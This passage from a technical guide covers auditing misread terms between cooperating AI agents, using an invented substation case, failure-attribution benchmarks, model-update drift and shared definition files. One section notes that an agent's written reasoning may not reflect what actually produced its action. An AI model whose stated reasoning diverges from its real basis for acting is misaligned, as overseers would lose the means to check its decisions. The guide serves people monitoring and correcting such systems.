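| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Inserted errors, also in Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Average over five sets of logs | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. In the results shown for Chen and colleagues, for example, they also gave the model the correct answer to the task. Without it, their method found the right step in 26.1% of cases. Guo and colleagues never gave their model the answer. Their averages are the highest of the eight methods they compared, but they ran all eight on one decision model, so the comparison doesn't show which system was the best of 2026.

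Models did far better on inserted errors than on natural ones. The inserted errors come from Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's developers put an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but an inserted error may stand out from the text around it. The natural logs can also be much longer. Whatever explains the gap, an operator who tests a judge only on inserted mismatches will probably overestimate how many real ones it catches.

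Results on natural failures have improved, but a better method may not be the reason. One of Zhang and colleagues' simple methods has a model choose which half of a log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. With GPT-4o, which was not given the correct answer to the task, this method found the right step in 6.9% of the Magentic-One logs. With the decision model that Guo and colleagues used, it did so in 31.0%, the same share as their own more elaborate method.

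The right step is harder to identify in longer logs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy at identifying it fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. When they accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, their best method on the Magentic-One logs reached 43%. A reviewer should therefore treat the named step as a place to start reading.

Results over many logs are more reliable than single verdicts. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. An operator can likewise compare terms by the share of handoffs the judge flags for each. If it flags 60 of 400 handoffs containing "stable" (15%) and 160 of 3,000 containing "complete" (5.3%), "stable" deserves attention first, because false flags alone would produce about the rate seen for "complete".

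People find these judgements difficult too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several expert views of what caused a failure.

Experts might disagree about which agent was at fault in the substation case. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, which could be the grid agent's choice of "stable". Chen and colleagues place responsibility later if an agent whose job was to catch the error missed it. Under their rule, an agent assigned to check announcements would be at fault. Others might blame the communications agent for misreading the message. An audit for misread terms only needs to identify the handoff and the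 word, even if the question of fault stays open. The operator can then decide which agent is easier to change.

### What an audit can miss

**The judge may share one agent's reading.** If the judge also takes "stable" to mean "fixed", it will attribute that reading to both agents and find no conflict. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model reads the word differently. It is safer to give the judge the written definition used in the sender's field and have someone from that field check a sample of its verdicts.

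**Matching words may not mean agreement.** *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of models chose short labels for online comments. The models' wording generally became more alike from round to round, and they sounded more confident. But each model could see summaries of what the others had written, and the researchers say such convergence may be mimicry. An auditor shouldn't count a reply like "Noted, Substation 7 is stable" from the communications agent as evidence of a shared reading.

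**Searching a log won't find a message that was never sent**, such as the load limit that the grid agent should have sent. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* recommends checking traces for such omissions as well as for changes in wording. An auditor can do this by starting from the actions. For every announcement that power is back, the auditor looks for an earlier message with the facts needed to justify it, and records a finding if there is none.

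**A reasoning trace may not show how the agent read the term.** Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and that the reasoning and the action sometimes visibly disagree. The same applies to explanations the agent gives when asked afterwards. Often the trace just repeats the word, as in "Substation 7 is stable, so I should draft the notice", which fits both readings. A trace can suggest what to test in a replay, but the replay is better evidence because it shows what the agent does.

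### A completed audit record

This record applies the procedure to the substation case. The technical details and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Handoff | Grid agent to communications agent, 14:12 UTC |
| Message | "Substation 7 is now stable." |
| Models | Both agents: model A, version 2.1. Judge: model B, version 1.4 |
| Sender's instructions and data | Report when a substation is within technical limits. Load limit at 14:12: 40 MW, below full load |
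| Receiver's instructions and retrieved text | Inform residents promptly. Two announcement templates, both using "stable" for a completed repair |
| Next action | At 14:14, published a notice that power was back and residents could use it normally |
| Candidate term | "stable", on the short list |
| Sender's reading, according to the judge | Covers the fragile substation and the one carrying its full load safely |
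| Receiver's reading, according to the judge | Covers only states in which every customer has power |
| Comparison | Conflict: the notice is unsafe if the substation is fragile |
| Reasoning trace | Repeats "stable" without explaining it; not used as evidence |
| Human review | A grid engineer confirmed that "stable" does not imply readiness for full load |
| Replay | Announced normal use in 18 of 20 runs with the original message, 1 of 20 with the sender's definition, and 19 of 20 with the receiver's |
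| Finding | Term mismatch, with no text lost between sender and receiver |
| Harm | Surge in demand and a second blackout |
| Repair | Send the load limit and permitted actions in separate fields; block notices of normal use unless the current record permits them |

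## Keeping meanings aligned after models and tasks change

After an operator repairs a misread term, agents can start to misread it again. If two agents pass a test of whether they read "stable" the same way, the result shows only how they read it that day, with particular models, instructions and documents, on particular kinds of case. Any of these can change, sometimes without the operator's knowledge.

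### What should trigger a recheck

| Change | Event that should trigger a recheck | Why a calendar alone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Either agent moves to another version | The provider often sets the date, which may fall the day after a test |
| New fine-tuning | A training run ends, before the new copy starts work | The agent's verdicts change all at once when the new copy goes live |
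| Edited prompt | Anyone saves a change to an agent's instructions or templates | Staff may make several edits between tests, so a failed test won't identify the cause |
| Changed database definition | Either agent loads a new version | The agents may load it on different days, so a mismatch can begin and end between tests |
| New kind of case | The first case of a type that the test didn't include | A test drawn from past cases can't contain a type that hasn't occurred yet |
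| Lost memory between rare meetings | A new session, a memory reset or a summary that replaces the history | The loss can come after the last scheduled test and before the next meeting |

Suppose an operator retests every 90 days and the agents exchange ten status messages a day. A change on a random day will go unnoticed for 45 days on average, or 450 messages.

A model update can greatly change how an agent applies a shared term. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), 20 models reviewed submissions to a machine learning conference under identical instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 82% of the papers in the main sample on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released in September, put 12% there. Of the 22 papers with usable reviews from both versions, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Two agents running on these versions would therefore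 have disagreed about "acceptable" on 68% of those papers. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the accept share fell by 52 percentage points. Running the same version twice changed at most five verdicts.

The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 further papers, although their accept shares differed by 44 points. Much of the change therefore looks like a shifted cutoff, which is the usual problem with threshold words such as "high-risk". But the newer version also found more to criticise. When Guo swapped the written critiques between versions, with all scores removed, the newer critiques alone lowered the accept share by 35 points. So an agent can give a new verdict because it notices different things about the case, and a clearer definition of the word may not help with that.

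Some updates make little difference. Of the 11 updates from one model generation to the next in the main sample, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points and five changed it by 12 points or less. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for predicting which cases a model will handle worse after an update, so rerunning the whole set is safest.

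In the same experiment, replacing the client program's standard instructions with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's accept share from 82% to 57% but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. Editing a shared template could therefore change one agent's ratings but not its partner's. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new prompt templates, retrieval systems and source documents can all alter behaviour without a visible change to the host program's code. An operator who watches only for software releases will miss these changes.

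### Changes that nobody announces

An event can trigger a recheck only if the operator learns of it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth kept its name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but did not give the promised notice in either case Facchini could check.

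Changes can also come faster. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one experiment gave opposite results in May and June 2026 on nominally the same fixed version of GPT-4o. The paper infers a silent update, but this is unconfirmed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, though this could be ordinary randomness, since the trial was small and manual. The same trial found that newer versions sometimes changed the format of structured output, so a typed record also needs rechecking after an update.

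Frequent small tests can catch model updates that the provider doesn't announce. The operator sends each agent the same 20 borderline cases every day and records the verdicts. A few verdicts will vary by chance, so the operator first needs a week or two of results to learn how much variation is normal. After that, the operator treats any jump beyond the normal range as a model update.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, gives a simple measure for comparing versions:

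*D = share of cases on which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one*

*D* compares an agent with its earlier self, but it is related to the contradiction rate, which compares two agents. If the agents judge the same saved cases before and after an update, the number of contradictions can rise by no more than the number of verdicts that changed. Suppose the grid and communications agents contradicted each other on two of 100 cases. If an update to the grid agent changes three of its verdicts, there can be at most five contradictions. The operator can find the exact number by comparing the grid agent's new verdicts with the communications agent's stored ones, provided the communications agent hasn't changed.

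*RADE* recommends using new cases from changed conditions alongside the saved set. For the substation agents, that might mean adding cases about battery sites before the first such site joins the network, because nobody has yet decided what "stable" means for a battery.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, and reinstating it only after it passes new tests. The proposal has not been tried, and suspending a grid agent during an outage would be drastic. A milder option is to suspend only the term being retested. The grid agent could then keep sending load limits but not use "stable" until that term has been retested.

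### Recertification and renegotiation

Schoenegger and colleagues propose repeating the original test at scheduled intervals, which they call recertification. Each time, both agents judge a new sample of recent events, and a term leaves the certified list if its upper bound is too high or its coverage too low. They advise testing more often where models change often, but still on a schedule. The events in the table above could also trigger the same procedure.

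Recertification can only remove terms. To restore one, Schoenegger and colleagues outline a second procedure, renegotiation:

1. Count how many decided verdicts (yes or no, not neutral) each agent has given on the term.
2. Treat the agent with more of them as the "more entrenched" one and take its reading as the reference.
3. Have the other agent adopt that reading.
4. Test both agents on fresh events, and restore the term if it passes.

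They tried both procedures in a 50-round simulation with two artificial agents, and made one agent's use of a term drift at round 10. With an unchanged list, disagreement on the listed terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the average list from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation raised the average to 4.0.

The 4.6% average is still below the 5% limit used in their simulations, so an operator who watched only the average would have seen nothing over the limit. But if a single term caused the whole rise and the agents used all terms equally often, that term's contradiction rate was about 13%.

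Repeated tests also remove some sound terms by chance. With 100 comparisons and a 5% limit, a term with a true contradiction rate of 1% passes a single test about 74% of the time, but passes four quarterly tests in a row only 29% of the time. With 300 comparisons, it would pass each test more than 99% of the time, so a few large tests after real changes are better than many small ones on a fixed schedule. Repeated renegotiation and retesting also gives a bad term more chances to pass by luck.

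### When the wrong reading prevails

The entrenchment rule makes some sense because it needs no human decision and favours the reading with more history, which other agents may already rely on. But the number of decided verdicts measures how often an agent commits to a verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

In the invented test of "stable", 25 of the 140 events received a decided verdict from only one agent. Suppose the communications agent gave 20 of these verdicts, because its documents never mention fault margins and so give it less reason for doubt. It would then have 120 decided verdicts to the grid agent's 105, and its reading would prevail. The grid agent would have to call a substation "stable" when it supplies every customer but is one fault away from a cascading failure. The agents would agree and pass the retest, and the term would return to the list with a meaning that hides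 the danger from readers.

The rule also works badly after a deliberate change. If a regulator lowers the score at which a customer counts as "high-risk", the agent with the new definition is right but has almost no history, so counting verdicts would restore the old limit.

Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation a sketch and say that practical systems may need something more sophisticated. They also don't specify how a language model adopts another agent's reading, which might require new instructions or further training. A better rule would present the contradictory cases to the person responsible for the consequences and let them decide. That person could also retire the word, an option the original rule doesn't include. For example, "within technical limits" and "can carry full load" could replace "stable", so neither agent would have to adopt the other's reading.

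### What long conversations and relays change

Several studies find that text changes as models rewrite it or hold long conversations. Most measure lost content or a change of subject, which can happen without any word changing its meaning.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* ran its chains for 100 rounds with models of seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards. In one chain of translations through Thai, a report that a lorry driver had been fined became a report that a small car had received compensation. The texts also steadily lost factual accuracy when the models rephrased 30 English news articles instead of translating. In translation, stricter instructions and a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) reduced the damage. The scores compare each text with the original, so they don't measure whether a model would apply "fined" to different events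 afterwards.

Stronger models can relay text almost without loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed task briefs containing 12 facts through six agents. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in all five message formats, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%. Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains, and the error survived to the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Relaying a term such as "stable" accurately would not prevent the receiving agent from misreading it.

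Instructions matter as well as strength. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told each agent to share "the important parts" of a news article with the next. After 100 relays, only 34% of the tracked details remained, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20. Names tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. In a separate test, texts that began with different degrees of certainty drifted towards a similar, moderate confidence. Dropping "probably" from "probably stable" is relay loss, because neither word has changed its meaning.

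*Agent Drift*, the simulation study mentioned at the start, concerns long-running work rather than relays. The paper refers to data from enterprise applications and 18-month observation windows, but its methods section describes only modelled agents, so the fall in task success it reports, from 87.3% to 50.6%, is a projection. It also uses "semantic drift" to mean a departure from the task's original intent, as when a financial agent gradually stresses opportunities over risks. Such an agent may still apply the term "risk" to the same cases as on the first day.

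In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three real models talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no task and no outside information. The models' vocabulary kept growing while the range of what they discussed stayed narrow, and none of 13 remedies reliably widened it. Further training was not the cause, because the models' parameters never changed. Kong and colleagues measured the similarity of whole passages, and text from different models remained distinguishable to the end, so the result does not show agents coming to agree on terms. Working agents also receive new data, which these groups did not.

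The clearest sign of a code changing its meaning comes from an invented language. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds of a game in which a sender used strings of letters to identify coloured shapes for a receiver. Some senders that kept private notes reassigned a string to a different shape partway through, so what the receiver had learned in earlier rounds misled it. The researchers suggest that this "convention drift" explains a late drop in accuracy. English words might be more stable because they already have meanings, which the strings did not.

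An operator can look for the same effect in a working system by saving a copy of an agent at the start of a long session and another after several hundred messages. Both copies then judge the same cases, several times each. If the later copy judges them differently, its use of the term has changed. If the verdicts match but the later messages omit facts, the problem is lost content. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes lost information from a third possibility, in which the message is complete but the receiver fails to use it.

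### Keeping the agreement outside the models

Agents that rarely interact usually don't form a convention of their own, so their agreement has to be recorded in a file outside the models. The versioned definition introduced earlier for typed records can serve this purpose if it also contains judged cases. The entry below is an invented example.

| Part | Entry for "stable" |
|---|---|
| Version | grid-status 3.3 |
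| Definition | Within technical limits, and one more fault would not set off a cascading failure. Implies nothing about how much load the substation can carry |
| Clear cases | Carrying its full load safely: yes. Shut down: no |
| Borderline cases | Out of danger but too fragile for a full load: yes. Supplying every customer but one fault from a cascading failure: no |
| Unsettled cases | Running on a temporary transformer: don't use the term; send the load limit and ask the duty engineer |
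| Owner | The chief grid engineer, who approves every change |
| Last test | Date, result, and both agents' model versions and instructions |

At each meeting, the software around the agents would do the following:

1. Load the same version of the file into both agents' instructions.
2. Compare their current models and instructions with those recorded at the last test. Any difference calls for a full retest.
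3. Give each agent a few borderline cases that are not in the file, without showing it the other's answers.
4. Compare the answers with ones that the owner has approved. Two agents that merely agree could share a mistake.
5. Allow consequential work if the answers are right. Otherwise, send only the underlying facts, or bring in a person.

The cases in the third step have to be new because an agent could copy the answers to old ones from the file. Five cases can reliably catch only a large change. If an agent now gives the wrong answer on 40% of borderline cases, five cases will expose at least one error 92% of the time. If it is wrong on 5%, that falls to 23%. The check therefore can't replace certification, but it would very probably catch a shift as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5.

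That comparison also suggests why the file needs cases as well as a rule. Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, but their accept shares still differed by 79 percentage points. A percentage is hard to apply to one paper at a time, so this was a weak definition. Judged examples near the boundary may work better, though Guo didn't try them.

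### What tests of shared memory have found

Talebirad and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in their game. Agents were right in 83% of the last 50 rounds when they had a shared table of the codes that had worked so far, which both could read and neither could edit. Agents with only their 20 most recent rounds to go on were right in 66%. The gap was wider in the early rounds, at 72% against 40%, and those rounds matter more for agents that seldom meet. Agents with private lists did worse than those with no lists, at 53% in the last rounds, because old and conflicting entries accumulated. Each figure averages only three runs of one model. Agents that kept private free-form notes reached 87% with a different set of codes, but the researchers didn't test the shared table with those codes.

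A shared file helps only if agents read it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a common store without telling them that it was shared. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation. When GPT-6 Astra agents were told to "check your workspace again before submitting", in all 50 runs at least one read another's entry. Without that instruction, this happened in one run of 50, and a separately built version of the experiment gave the same result. The agents had looked only once, at the start, when the store was empty. Software should therefore load the definition instead of leaving the agent to fetch it, and reload it if it changes during a session.

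One run also contained a small term mismatch. Two agents working on different number sequences both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so the second overwrote the first. The first agent read back 77, recognised that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. It caught the error only because it already knew the answer, and a communications agent reading someone else's entry for "stable" would not have that knowledge. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend prefixing stored names with their source and logging access to the store. The operator should also let agents propose changes to definitions but not make them.

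In *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, Park, Kang and Kwon trained a coordinator that combines what each agent knows into a shared context, and they report steadier teamwork in a cooking game. Each agent saw only part of the kitchen, so the result supports sharing facts more than sharing definitions.

None of these experiments stored the meaning of an ordinary word in a file, separated the agents for weeks, updated one of them and then tested whether the file restored agreement. An operator can run a smaller version of this test on old incidents. Both agents start new sessions, one on a newer model, and judge the same incidents with no file, with the definition alone, and with the definition plus borderline examples. If adding the borderline examples doesn't change the contradiction rate, they aren't worth including in the prompt.
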